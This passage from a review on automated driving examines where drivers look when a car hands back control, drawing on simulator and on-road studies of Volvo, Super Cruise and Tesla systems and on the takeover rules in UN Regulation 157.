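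These experiments did not track gaze, but the times allow a rough comparison with Lu's video clips. A driver who has been reading typically takes the wheel after about six seconds, including the time spent putting the magazine down. People needed to watch the clips for 7 to 12 seconds before their picture of the traffic stopped improving. If the two results are comparable, these drivers typically start driving before they have a full picture and must keep searching after the takeover, even though it was no surprise. Eriksson's drivers had usually driven manually less than a minute earlier, so they would remember some of the traffic. A driver returning after half an hour would have more to catch up on.

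### Less searching, or the same searching earlier?

If notice makes drivers search earlier, they should scan widely while the automation is still on, and then scan less after taking over than drivers without notice do. The Japanese experiments support the first prediction. In Leeds, percent road centre took 15 to 20 seconds to climb to its peak after the distraction-triggered disengagements. In Sato's data, gaze on the road ahead climbed for 5 to 20 seconds after the monitoring request. Drivers with a minute's notice seem to go through roughly the same change in gaze before the handover as the Leeds drivers did after it.

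The results match only partly, because in Leeds the average fell again until about 40 to 45 seconds, whereas in Sato's experiment it held steady. Some of the difference may come from driving itself. A person in control has to check the speed and correct the steering, unlike someone who is only watching, so some of the looks that follow a handover cannot happen earlier.

The second half of the prediction has much less support. The main test, by Pampel and colleagues, found no significant difference in a small sample on an empty road. Hasegawa and colleagues found better lane changes after a minute of preparation, but an earlier mirror check or having both hands free can also improve a lane change. Neither experiment shows the same drivers searching more before the handover and less after it.

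A researcher could test this by counting drivers' looks at the mirrors, instruments and neighbouring lanes from a minute before the handover to a minute after it. If notice leads drivers to search earlier, the total should stay about the same, but more of the looks should come before the handover. If notice makes the search more efficient, the total should drop. If drivers ignore the notice, both the total and the timing should match those of drivers given no notice. The recordings would need to cover the whole transition, as they do in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a pair of studies of 37 and 29 people that recorded drivers' gaze and assessed their awareness before and after the takeover. The researchers would need to ask half the drivers to stop other activities and give the other half only an alert, so that the researchers decide who uses the time.

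Even drivers who use all of the advance notice would have to look around again at the end, because information about traffic goes out of date. Suppose a car is gaining on the driver from behind at 20 km/h and will be alongside at the handover. Fifty seconds earlier it is nearly 280 metres back, where a driver checking the mirror has little reason to pay attention to it. Five seconds before the handover it is 28 metres back. Drivers can find out early which lane leads to the exit and how busy the road is, but they have to wait until the last few seconds to check for cars alongside. A driver who makes that check just after taking the wheel will have a lower percent road centre for a good reason.

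## What do drivers look at after disengagements on real roads?

Two research groups have filmed drivers' eyes on public roads as their cars handed back control. In both studies, many drivers looked first at the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel, even if they had been watching the road until then. Distraction alone therefore can't explain why drivers look away from the road at a handover.

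### Six seconds on a ring road

Pipkorn and colleagues had 30 Volvo employees drive two laps of about 30 km on a ring road in Gothenburg, in the test car with hidden controls in the back seat. The speed limit was 70 or 80 km/h. During automation, drivers could read or use a phone. Each driver received four takeover requests, each after four to six minutes of automation and close to the limits of the operational design domain, such as a motorway exit. A tone sounded, and the instrument cluster showed "Autopilot ending" and a red bar that shrank over six seconds. To take over, drivers pressed two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds while two turquoise bars on the same display moved towards each other. They had practised this several times.

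| Period | Gaze on the road |
|---|---|
| Last 30 s of automation | 41% |
| Moment of the request | 37% |
| 1 s after the request | 8% |
| First 6 s after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 s after the request | 71% |
| Manual driving on the same stretches | 75% over 30 s, 71% over the middle 15 s |

Values for longer periods are medians, and values for single moments are averages over all recordings. During automation, 38% of looks away from the road lasted more than two seconds, compared with 2% in manual driving.

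Drivers were watching the road at 37% of the requests, but one second later only 8% were, so more than three-quarters of those who had been watching must have looked away. In what appear to be the same drives, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023, *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*) found that in 72% of responses, drivers looked at the instrument cluster before they put their hands on the wheel, put a foot on the accelerator or switched the automation off. This was true wherever they had been looking. All of them had switched the automation off within ten seconds, which suggests that some took longer than the six seconds they had.

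At 75% of the requests, drivers looked at the cluster at least twice in the first six seconds, and at only 5% they looked exactly once. They directed 34% of their gaze at the road over those six seconds, so many must have looked up and then down again. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that earlier research focused mainly on how quickly drivers took over, and that some studies of gaze considered only the first look at the road, which comes within two to three seconds of a request on average. Measuring only that first look would count drivers as having returned their attention to the road even if they immediately checked the display again.

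These early looks at the cluster probably did little harm, because the hidden driver was steering until the participant pressed the buttons. The risk comes between about 6 and 15 seconds after the request, when most participants were driving but still looked at the road less than usual. At 80 km/h, the car covers 200 metres in that time.

The 15-second recovery time is uncertain. Pipkorn and colleagues chose the start of the recovered period by inspecting the combined curve, then tested whether gaze in that period differed from manual driving. Because they chose a period in which gaze had levelled off, the test was likely to find no difference. The paper also reports z = −2.67 with p = .79, but that z corresponds to a p of about .008, which would be significant at the paper's threshold of .01. The two medians are only 0.1 points apart, so a misplaced decimal point is more likely than a real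 difference. The 15 seconds are also counted from the request, so a driver who used all six seconds before taking over had been in control for only nine.

The Gothenburg average shows no later fall like the one after the Leeds cut-outs, but the recordings stop 30 seconds after the request. If drivers took five seconds to switch off the automation, the Leeds peak at 15 to 20 seconds would correspond to 20 to 25 seconds after the Gothenburg request, leaving only five to ten seconds in which a fall could appear.

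Repeating the request made no significant difference to how much drivers looked at the road. In the first six seconds, the median share of gaze on the road was between 35% and 37% for all four requests (p = .40). From 15 to 30 seconds, the p-value was .05, which falls short of the corrected threshold. By the fourth request, drivers knew what the tone meant and roughly how long each stretch of automation lasted, so looks caused by surprise should have become rarer. But the practice runs may have removed most of the surprise before the first recording, and four requests in one hour are weak evidence about months of use. Drivers also had a reason to look down each time, since the display showed how much time they had left.

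Practice may speed up drivers' hand responses more than their gaze responses. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two on-road studies from 2023 in which drivers took over faster with each ride. In the Gothenburg drives, drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with how many requests they had already had.

The setting may have made drivers look away more than they otherwise would. They knew that a Volvo driver sat behind them, and the researchers had described him as a safety measure. His presence may explain why one participant looked away for almost an entire stretch of automation. In the manual comparison, the same people drove alone.

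### A month with Super Cruise

The Gothenburg drivers were allowed to look away, and most were doing so when the request came. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied a Level 2 system, which requires drivers to keep watching the road. Between April 2018 and May 2019, 14 people from the Boston area each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month. Its Super Cruise system allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways while a camera monitors the driver's attention. The cars, owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), filmed the driver's face throughout.

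Drivers covered 5,514 miles (about 8,900 km) with Super Cruise on. The system disengaged with an immediate takeover request 265 times, about once every 21 miles (33 km). Individual drivers had between 0 and 52 of these disengagements. Gershon and colleagues analysed the 187 events in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and the system had been on for at least ten seconds. In 89% of these events, the car kept controlling its speed, so the driver only had to steer.

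Before a disengagement, drivers directed 80% of their glances at the road on average, about twice the Gothenburg figure. In the ten seconds afterwards, this fell to 69%, while the share directed at the instrument cluster rose from 6% to 24%. The median share for the road fell from 91% to 69%, but the 15th percentile barely changed, from 58% to 54%, so the drop came mainly from events in which drivers watched the road closely.

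That makes the Super Cruise results some of the best real-world evidence that a handover disturbs gaze in drivers who were not distracted. The size of the drop also matches Louw and colleagues' simulator experiment, where the automation failed without an alert and drivers who were not playing a game went from 75% to 64%. Super Cruise did alert its drivers, so an alert doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

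Gershon and colleagues used an algorithm to find when the share of gaze on the road shifted to a new level. It stayed the same for 0.3 seconds after the disengagement request, was at its lowest for the next 5.8 seconds, and began to recover 6.1 seconds after the request. Gaze on the road was still below its earlier level when the recordings stopped at ten seconds, so they don't show how long full recovery took.

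Drivers' hands returned to the wheel much sooner than their gaze recovered. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time before the disengagements, but after 1.5 seconds most had at least one hand on it. They began steering after 2.4 seconds if they had been driving hands-free and 1.8 seconds if they hadn't. Super Cruise kept the car in its lane until they began steering. A driver who started at 2.4 seconds then steered for nearly four more seconds, or more than 100 metres at 110 km/h, in the period when drivers looked at the road least.

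### More switching, fewer places

In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, a conference paper on the same events, the same researchers (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer) counted how often drivers' gaze moved from one area to another.

| Move | 10 s before | 10 s after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to cluster | 262 | 412 | +57% |
| Cluster to road | 156 | 503 | +222% |
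| Road to lap or centre console | 99 | 54 | −45% |
| Road to mirrors | 103 | 93 | −10% |
| All moves | 845 | 1,218 | +44% |

Drivers shifted their gaze more often after disengagements, from an average of 4.5 times per event to 6.5. The increase is 43% in the journal paper. Looks at the road became shorter, with the 85th-percentile length falling from 6.6 seconds before the disengagement to 1.8 seconds after it. Looks away from the road did not change significantly in length.

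Drivers switched more often after disengagements because they kept looking back and forth between the road and the cluster. According to the journal paper's model, a driver who looked away from the road before a disengagement had a 42% chance of looking at the cluster, 28% of looking at a mirror, and 27% of looking at the lap or the centre console. Afterwards the chances were 69%, 18% and 12%. When these figures are scaled to add up to 100%, their entropy falls from 1.55 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58, to 1.18 bits, which means that the next look away from the road became easier to predict. In both periods, nearly every look away ended with a return to the road.

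Whether gaze became more erratic therefore depends on the definition. Drivers switched their gaze more often, and their average gaze on the road dropped and began to climb again within ten seconds. But by the entropy measure, their gaze was more orderly than before. For example, a driver might look at the road for 1.5 seconds and at the instrument cluster for 0.8 seconds, and repeat the cycle four times, which is frequent movement in a regular pattern.

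Reassuringly, most of the narrowing came from drivers looking less at the lap and the centre console, where phones and the touchscreen are. The number of looks from the road to the mirrors fell only slightly, from 103 to 93. It is less reassuring that drivers who were about to steer did not check the mirrors more often, though most were probably staying in their lane, where mirrors matter less than before a lane change.

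The increase in switching may be larger than the table shows. Before the disengagements, drivers moved their gaze from the road to the cluster 262 times but back only 156 times. Taken at face value, these counts mean that about 100 looks at the cluster ended after the disengagement, so more than half of all drivers would have been looking at it when Super Cruise switched off. Yet the cluster received only 8% of gaze in the five seconds before. The most likely explanation is that the analysis assigned each move to the period in which the previous look began, which would put many drivers' first reaction to the disengagement in the "before" column. If all 106 surplus moves belong in the other column, switching rose by nearly 80%.

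Gershon and colleagues also tested whether the patterns of movement differed before and after disengagement, and reported a chi-squared value of 24,465. A value that large can't come from about 2,000 observed moves. It probably reflects the 10,000 samples their computer simulation drew, and a larger simulation would have given a larger value. The raw counts are better evidence than the p-value, but they come from at most 14 people, and one driver had 52 of the 265 disengagements.

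### When the driver takes over

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model of drivers' glances from 290 disengagements that drivers started themselves, the most predictable kind. These took place on motorways in non-critical situations. Autopilot, like Super Cruise, is a Level 2 system.

Drivers looked at the road more after they switched Autopilot off than before. With Autopilot on, their glances away from the road were longer than in manual driving and less often related to driving. They mostly looked down or at the centre console, and 22% of these glances lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not compensate with longer glances at the road.

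*Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), by the same MIT group, studied 16 Tesla owners. As soon as they engaged Autopilot, glances downwards and to the centre console rose above 18%, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. These changes lasted until drivers approached the disengagement. People who know they are about to take over therefore seem to return their hands to the wheel and their eyes to the road in advance, much as Hasegawa and colleagues' drivers did when a simulator gave them a minute to prepare.

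Drivers looked at the road more after expected handovers and less after unexpected ones, but expectation may not be the cause, because the cars, the drivers and where they were looking beforehand also differed. Super Cruise drivers were already giving the road 80% of their glances, perhaps because the car's camera triggers alerts when they seem inattentive, so that share had more room to fall than to rise. Tesla owners who had been looking at the centre console had more room to increase theirs. If drivers in both cars ended up looking at the road about 70% of the time, the share would fall in Super Cruise and rise in the Tesla even if expectation made no difference. Drivers who switch Autopilot off also have no message to read, which may also contribute to the difference.

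Drivers who choose to take over often do so because of something they can see. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of Level 2 disengagements from 364 drivers in 99 car models, mostly in North America. They kept 6,206 clips in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another car, and left out turns, deliberate lane changes and stops at red lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median margin was only 0.08 seconds, but the order shows that the disengagement often resulted from the driver's decision.

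Wang and Zhou also fitted a model to how drivers brake after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted for the distance left. Among 749 safety-critical takeovers they reviewed, 43% involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead and 11% involved a car cutting in. By the definitions used for the simulator experiments, many of these resemble system-limit failures with a visible cause, and the driver has presumably been watching that cause develop.

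The cameras faced the road, so the clips contain no gaze data, but they show when a glance at the dashboard would be most dangerous. In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower value in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Some of this is a selection effect, because a closing gap tends to keep closing until the driver brakes hard enough. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The typical closing conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter were unresolved after five seconds.

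One second after the request, almost all the Gothenburg drivers were looking away from the road. The comparison with drivers braking for a car ahead is loose, because those drivers are usually looking at that car, and the Gothenburg automation was still driving when its drivers looked away. The comparison would apply if the automation disengaged just as the traffic in front slowed down, because drivers would then look at the display at about the time the margin was smallest.

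### Asking why

Bazilinskyy and colleagues had drivers talk aloud throughout the drive to record what they were thinking, rather than where they were looking. The eight participants train examiners at the Dutch driving test organisation. In November 2024 they rode through real traffic jams in a converted Renault Espace with a simulated Level 3 system. They sat in the back, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing a live view of the road, while a hidden driver drove. In total, they received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took over 43 times without a request.

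The assessors wanted to know why a takeover request had come. "During a takeover moment then you also quickly look for the cause," one said. Another was surprised by a request when little was happening, and wondered whether he had missed something or the system had reacted to a motorcyclist. A third guessed that traffic lights were the cause. The experimenters were free to issue some requests at random, so there may have been no cause to find. The tablet that announced the requests changed colour according to urgency but gave no reason.

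This might help to explain the looks at the cluster, if Super Cruise drivers were also searching for a cause. But the assessors said they checked the mirrors at once, which one called a quick 360-degree check, whereas Super Cruise drivers did not look in the mirrors more often after a disengagement. The assessors are professionals with a habit of scanning, as two of them acknowledged, and thinking aloud may have made them more thorough. The researchers filmed them but did not analyse their gaze, so we cannot compare what they said with what they did.

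The language model Gemini 3 Pro Preview sorted the transcripts into themes, and a member of the research team checked the quotations against the recordings. The researchers gave the same prompt to three other models. One produced the same theme about understanding why, one produced a broader theme about the system being transparent and predictable, and one produced neither. The assessors clearly asked why, but it is less certain how much this mattered to them compared with the other topics they discussed.

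### Predictability on real roads

None of these studies varied how predictable the disengagement was. Every Gothenburg request used the same tone and gave drivers the same six seconds. The location may have suggested to drivers that automation was about to end, but the researchers did not ask whether they had expected it. Super Cruise disengaged for various reasons, including faults, road works and drivers accelerating too hard, and Gershon and colleagues analysed them together. Only about 6% of the disengagements (about 17 of 265) happened on ramps, in construction zones or in tunnels, where drivers get a clue from the road, and these were too few for a useful comparison with the rest.

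Researchers might still be able to use the MIT recordings to separate the effects of surprise from those of distraction. The cars logged their position, and the researchers had chosen people who commuted by motorway. If Super Cruise repeatedly disengaged at the same spot on a driver's commute, the driver could expect it by the third or fourth time. Researchers could then compare gaze during disengagements at familiar and new spots late in the same month, when drivers were equally used to the car. If surprise matters, drivers should look at the cluster less, or start looking at it earlier, where they expect a disengagement.

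The video also shows where each driver was looking when the system disengaged, so the researchers could split both groups into drivers who were watching the road and drivers who were not. This would be a rough, real-world version of the comparison missing from the 2014 experiment, but the sample would be small. About 80% of drivers' glances beforehand were at the road, so perhaps 40 of the 187 events began with the driver looking elsewhere. Only some of those 40 would be repeat visits to the same spot, and those would come from a handful of drivers.

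## Why would an unexpected handover disturb gaze?

Comparing familiar and new spots on a commute could show that surprise changes where drivers look, but it wouldn't show why. There are at least five possible explanations, and several can apply to the same handover:

- The driver's eyes start somewhere else, such as on a phone, and have to return to the road. Percent road centre should start low, climb once and then stay level.
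- The driver has lost track of the traffic and has to rebuild a picture of it. Extra looks should go to the mirrors and neighbouring lanes, and there should be more of them in heavy traffic.
- The driver wants to know what the car is doing and why it stopped driving. Extra looks should go to the instrument cluster, or wherever the car shows its status.
- Steering needs its own pattern of eye movements, which automation has interrupted. Gaze should settle as steering does, and it should take as long after an announced handover as after a sudden one.
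- The driver did not foresee the event and could not prepare. Gaze should be less steady than after an expected handover, even if drivers were watching the road both times.

Of these explanations, only the lack of preparation is about surprise itself. Having to look back at the road and having lost track of traffic are mainly effects of distraction, and the steering explanation is about giving up control. Drivers may check the system at any handover, but those who don't know why the automation stopped also have to look for the reason.

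### Catching up with the traffic

In the 2014 study, drivers' attention to the road fell again later in the minute after the automation cut out. Drivers moving their eyes back to the road can't explain that later drop, but their need to work out what the traffic was doing could.

Goncalves, Louw and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Motor Control Requirements on Drivers' Eye-Gaze Pattern*, tested whether drivers search the traffic differently when the car is steering. In the Leeds simulator, 29 people made 12 motorway lane changes in each of three drives. Each time, a vehicle pulled in ahead and slowed to about 50 mph (80 km/h), and drivers could overtake when they liked. In one drive they drove manually. In another, with Level 2 automation, they took control to change lane. In the third, which the researchers call fully automated, they only moved the indicator lever and the car changed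 lane.

Before the slow vehicle appeared, drivers looked at the road centre less in the automated drives than in the manual one. As the lane change approached, gaze patterns in the three drives converged. In every drive, attention to the road centre dropped about two seconds before the car left its lane and rose again as the car moved across. In the seconds around that drop, all drivers looked to the right in the manual drive, compared with 90% with Level 2 automation and 86% in the fully automated drive.

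Drivers who had a decision to make therefore searched the traffic in much the same way whether or not they were steering. None of them was surprised, since they chose when to act and spent nearly ten seconds on average behind the slow vehicle first. After an unexpected handover, the driver would have to do the same search later, while getting used to steering again.

### Checking what the car is doing

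The lane-change experiment also shows that drivers check the system even when they are not surprised. From the moment the slow vehicle appeared, the vertical spread of gaze was highest in the Level 2 drive, the only one with a change of control. The lower part of the view, which included the instrument cluster, received 11% of fixations before the lane change and 15% in the ten seconds after drivers returned to their lane. Goncalves and colleagues think drivers were probably confirming that the change of control had worked, although a beep had already signalled it.

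Some of these looks may have had other purposes. Drivers had to return to 70 mph before the automation would switch on again, so they needed to check the speedometer. The lower area also included the road just in front of the car. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis of vertical spread included only 18 of the 29 drivers.

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, measured looks at the speedometer separately from looks at the system's display. Their 34 participants drove a Level 3 simulator with no non-driving task. A tablet showed what the automation was doing and prompted them to take control at several points. The table shows each area's share of fixations relative to its share in manual driving, which is set at 1.

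| Area | Automated driving | Taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Speedometer | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Central mirror | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Tablet | 1.8 | 9 |

Drivers looked at the speedometer more than three times as often when taking over as during automation, but no more often than in ordinary manual driving (p = .99), so they seem to have returned to a normal habit. Glances at the tablet did set takeovers apart, but drivers had to look at it to read the request, so those glances don't show how much they were checking the system on their own initiative. The ratios for the tablet and mirror are also rough, because drivers seldom looked at either in manual driving and the researchers added a small constant to every value.

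Cai and colleagues write that drivers looked at the speedometer more and more during takeovers, but their model shows no reliable trend (p = .50 for the time spent looking at it). They also link the fluctuations in their data to the unpredictability described by Merat and colleagues, but their experiment did not vary predictability, and the system asked drivers to take control each time. The experiment does show that takeovers change where people look even when they have no other task to stop.

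On real roads, drivers who have been watching the road also look at the cluster after a disengagement, and neither experiment suggests that surprise is necessary for this. Surprise could still make the check longer. A driver who reaches an announced exit knows why the automation is stopping and only needs to confirm that it has, while a driver who gets a takeover request on an apparently normal road may search both the display and the traffic for a cause. Giving the reason in the request should therefore shorten the search after an unexpected handover but make little difference at an announced exit.

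### How steering guides the eyes

The steering explanation applies even to a driver who has watched the road throughout and knows exactly what the system is doing. Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019), in *Getting back into the loop*, set it out in a review that deliberately leaves distraction aside. They describe manual steering as a loop, which works roughly like this:

1. The driver looks at a point on the intended path, usually one to two seconds ahead.
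2. The angle of the eyes and head relative to the car's direction, together with the movement of the scene, tells the driver how much to steer.
3. The driver turns the wheel, the car changes direction and the view changes with it.
4. The eyes follow the point as it comes closer, then jump to a new one. This happens two or three times a second.

Guiding fixations are looks at points one to two seconds ahead. Drivers also occasionally make look-ahead fixations, which land farther along the road and help with planning. Gaze and steering affect each other. When experimenters make drivers stare at a point to one side of their path, their steering shifts, and when drivers no longer have to steer, they look farther ahead.

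The loop also keeps drivers calibrated, meaning they know how strongly the car will respond to a given turn of the wheel. The response depends on speed, the road surface and the car itself. Someone who last drove slowly on a dry road may get control back at motorway speed in the rain, and may at first turn the wheel too far. Drivers can look away for a second or two without much effect on their steering, but automation can interrupt the loop for minutes or hours.

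Mole and colleagues found only one study that examined this recalibration closely in real cars. In 2016, Russell and colleagues made the steering more sensitive between periods of manual control. Drivers steered jerkily at first and needed up to ten lane changes, each with about 15 seconds of manual steering, to steer as smoothly as before. Making the wheel heavier had little effect. A driver who resumes control of an unchanged car on the same road presumably has less to relearn.

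This may help explain why steering corrections were rare in the first ten seconds after both timed and distraction-triggered disengagements in the 2014 experiment. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021) addressed part of the separate question of whether interrupted steering also disturbs gaze. In *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, they compared gaze with and without steering on the same journey.

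Earlier comparisons of manual and automated driving changed both the task and the view, because an automated car takes a slightly different line from a human driver. Mole and colleagues avoided this by replaying each driver's own steering. Participants in a fixed-base simulator drove round an oval track at 8 m/s (29 km/h), with bends of 25 metres in radius. They steered on some stretches, and on others kept their hands on the wheel, ready to take over, while the car repeated a path they had steered earlier or followed a standard recorded path.

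Drivers looked 2.0 seconds ahead when steering, 2.17 seconds ahead during replays and 2.22 seconds ahead on the standard path. At the speed they were travelling, 0.2 seconds is 1.6 metres. Under automation, their eyes still followed one waypoint and then jumped to the next. Drivers apparently need little input from their hands to keep up this pattern, at least while they are watching the road and have nothing else to look at, as in this scene of only grass and white lines.

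Most studies of handovers would not detect a change this small. Suppose a driver's eyes are 1.2 metres above the road and the car is travelling at 70 mph. A point two seconds ahead is 63 metres away and about 1.1° below the horizon, while a point 2.2 seconds ahead is about 1.0° below it. Both points fall well inside any of the areas that researchers use for percent road centre. Interrupted steering could explain the rough wheel movements seen after a disengagement, but a shift in how far ahead drivers look could not produce a swing from 58% to 80% in percent road centre.

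The experiment is a limited test of handovers. If the bends were half circles, a lap took about 50 seconds and the automated stretches probably lasted only about 25. The pattern might be weaker after half an hour of automation. The experiment also compared steering with not steering, so it doesn't show how gaze behaves in the seconds after a driver takes over. Other studies have found larger differences. In work by Schnebelen and colleagues, cited by Mole and colleagues, look-ahead fixations in bends rose from 4.5% to 32.3% under automation, although 70% to 80% of gaze still went to the nearer region.

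### A handover as an interruption

A driver who expects a handover can prepare for it, and a theory of interruptions suggests what that preparation involves. *Interrupted by my car?* (Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues, 2019) adapts a general account of how people deal with interruptions at work and in the laboratory, and divides the process into ten stages. In the first six, the driver notices an alert or decides to look up, turns away from the non-driving task for the first time, takes in the traffic, puts the task aside, takes control and drives. In the other four, the driver returns to the task once the car is driving again.

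The early stages overlap, and a driver may switch between the road and the task several times before putting the task aside. In one scenario the researchers invented, a driver is writing an email when the car gives 30 seconds' notice of road works. The driver finishes the last two sentences, glancing up now and then, and takes over calmly. With 10 seconds' notice, the same driver drops the tablet, misses a merging lane and nearly crashes.

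On this account, people switch back and forth after most interruptions, and surprise affects when they do it rather than causing it. Drivers who get notice can switch while the car is still driving, but those who don't must do it while driving themselves, when researchers record it as unsteady gaze. A driver who looks up unprompted already knows something about the traffic and may pass through the stages faster. This fits the Toronto drivers, who looked back at the road before a visible system limit.

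One weakness of the framework as an explanation is that it doesn't specify how long any stage lasts, so it can fit almost any pattern of gaze. But researchers can time the stages with eye tracking and tablet data, which would let them test whether surprise only delays the process. Gaze curves usually start at the disengagement, but researchers could start them at the driver's last touch of the tablet instead. The curves for expected and unexpected handovers should then look alike if surprise only delays the process, and still differ if it disturbs gaze in some other way.

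Distraction can also last longer than the task. Janssen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Strayer and colleagues, in which drivers responded more slowly for up to 27 seconds after they had finished using an in-car device. The study didn't measure gaze, but it makes a late effect on gaze plausible.

Surprise could also act directly, by startling the driver. Janssen and colleagues mention that an unexpected alert might do this and make the takeover worse, but they also cite brain studies in which people responded less to unexpected sounds while driving or riding in an automated car. A startled driver should look up at once, while one who hardly registers the sound should look up late. Startle from an alert probably did not cause the 2014 results, since Merat and colleagues describe no alert.

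### Modelling the first seconds

Sun and colleagues built a computer model of a driver who has just taken over and whose perception and reactions are imperfect. The simulated driver misjudges distances to other vehicles, is especially wary of vehicles that are rapidly getting closer, and acts after a delay of up to two seconds. The typical error in judging a distance r is

σ(r) = min(√(σ₀² + (k·r)²), σₘₐₓ)

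Here σ₀ is the error at close range and σₘₐₓ is the largest error allowed. The researchers choose k so that the error reaches σₘₐₓ at 150 metres. With σ₀ at 1 metre and σₘₐₓ at 5 metres, the simulated driver's error for a car 50 metres away is typically 1.9 metres. The model combines successive estimates, so its estimate of the traffic becomes more accurate over time, much as a returning driver's should.

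The program estimates each real driver's limitations from the last half second of driving and predicts the next three seconds. Sun and colleagues tested it on their simulator recordings of 1,312 takeovers before road works at 100 km/h. In 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the model warned at least half a second ahead in 89.5% of cases, compared with 41.5% for a version without the human limitations. This is good evidence that drivers' limitations vary from moment to moment after a takeover. The test doesn't show how often the model would raise a false alarm, because all 200 cases ended in a collision.

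The researchers then compared the estimated errors with drivers' eye movements. On average, more than three-quarters of the periods with unusually high estimated error overlapped with abnormal gaze. But any overlap counted as a match, and at least a third of all frames count as abnormal under their definition, so many matches could have arisen by chance. About half the periods of abnormal gaze did not overlap with high estimated error.

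The model cannot yet account for surprise, because it has no term for what the driver expects and every request in the experiment came 4 to 10 seconds before the handover. It also does not predict where the driver looks, since it receives an estimate of the surrounding traffic at every step. Repeating the experiment with some unannounced handovers could still help to separate the explanations. Poor knowledge of the traffic should lead to larger errors in distance, and lack of preparation to a longer delay. Sun and colleagues have not compared the estimated delay with gaze, so researchers would first need to check how the two are related.

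### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time and seeing whether the unsteady gaze disappears.

| Explanation | Affects drivers who were watching the road? | Affects expected handovers? | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes start elsewhere | No | Yes, if the driver keeps looking away | Disengaging only when the eyes are on the road |
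| Lost picture of the traffic | Less | Yes, but drivers can catch up beforehand | An empty road |
| Checking the system | Yes | Yes, but with no need to look for a cause | A spoken message giving the status and the reason |
| Interrupted steering | Yes | Yes | Leaving the steering on and returning only speed control |
| No preparation | Yes | No | Advance notice that the driver uses |

Advance notice alone is a poor test because any benefit could have several causes. Notice helps drivers prepare, brings their eyes back to the road, gives them time to study the traffic and tells them what the car is about to do. The other changes in the table are more specific. For example, a spoken message removes a reason to look at the instrument cluster without giving drivers any information about the cars behind.

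When automation failed silently in Louw and colleagues' study, even attentive drivers looked at the dashboard more. Repeating the test with a voice that says "steering off" at the moment of failure might help show why. If the extra looks at the dashboard disappeared, checking the system would be their likely cause. If drivers still looked around more than after a switch-off announced in advance, surprise would be a stronger candidate.

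Sun and colleagues may already have the data for a related test. Half of their takeover requests included a notice of road construction ahead and a warning about vehicles behind, while the other half included only an instruction to take over. The researchers recorded gaze throughout, and drivers monitored the road in one of the four task conditions. Comparing the two kinds of request in that condition would show whether knowing the reason steadies gaze when drivers are not distracted. However, all the requests concerned the same kind of road works, so drivers could probably guess the reason by the later trials.

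## How should a car hand back control?

Telling drivers the reason for a takeover request might shorten their search for a cause, but United Nations Regulation 157, which sets rules for Level 3 cars, doesn't require it. The request must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and the carmaker decides whether to add an explanation. Even if the driver isn't shown the reason, the car must record it, in categories such as planned event, unplanned event, system failure and unavailable driver.

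Carmakers also have to decide when the car should ask the driver to take over, where it should show the request and what it should do if the driver doesn't respond. Experiments on these choices measured reaction times and steering more often than gaze, so they give only indirect evidence of what would keep drivers' gaze steady.

### What Regulation 157 requires

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, and for a system failure, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The handover then follows a fixed order:

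1. The car shows a visual signal, adds a sound or a vibration, and keeps driving. It also shuts off any film or game on its own screens.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the request more urgent and adds a vibration if there wasn't one already.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, at the earliest ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².
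4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again without restarting the engine.

After a severe failure, the car may skip the ten seconds and start the manoeuvre at once. Systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may be able to stop somewhere safer than a traffic lane.

Drivers can take over by steering, by using the pedals while holding the wheel, or by pressing a dedicated control. Once the car has issued a takeover request, they can also take hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms they are attentive. They count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task. The regulation sets no minimum time for any of these. To use the dedicated control, drivers must be in charge of the steering, for example by holding the wheel, but the rule does not require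 them to look up.

During automated driving, the car applies a lower standard, which the regulation calls availability. It must detect at least two signs of an available driver within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control. If it can't, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. Someone absorbed in a film easily passes this test, as intended at Level 3. Someone who faints could go undetected for 30 seconds, and would then get 15 seconds of warning and at least 10 seconds of takeover request before the car began to stop. At 110 km/h, the car would cover about 1.7 km in that time.

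### What the seconds mean at 110 km/h

At 110 km/h, a car travels 30.6 metres every second. The table uses that speed to work out the distance a car covers in the times given in the regulation and in the experiments on real roads and in Leeds.

| Time | Distance | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 122 m | Latest point for making a request more urgent |
| 6 s | 183 m | Time the Gothenburg drivers had to take over |
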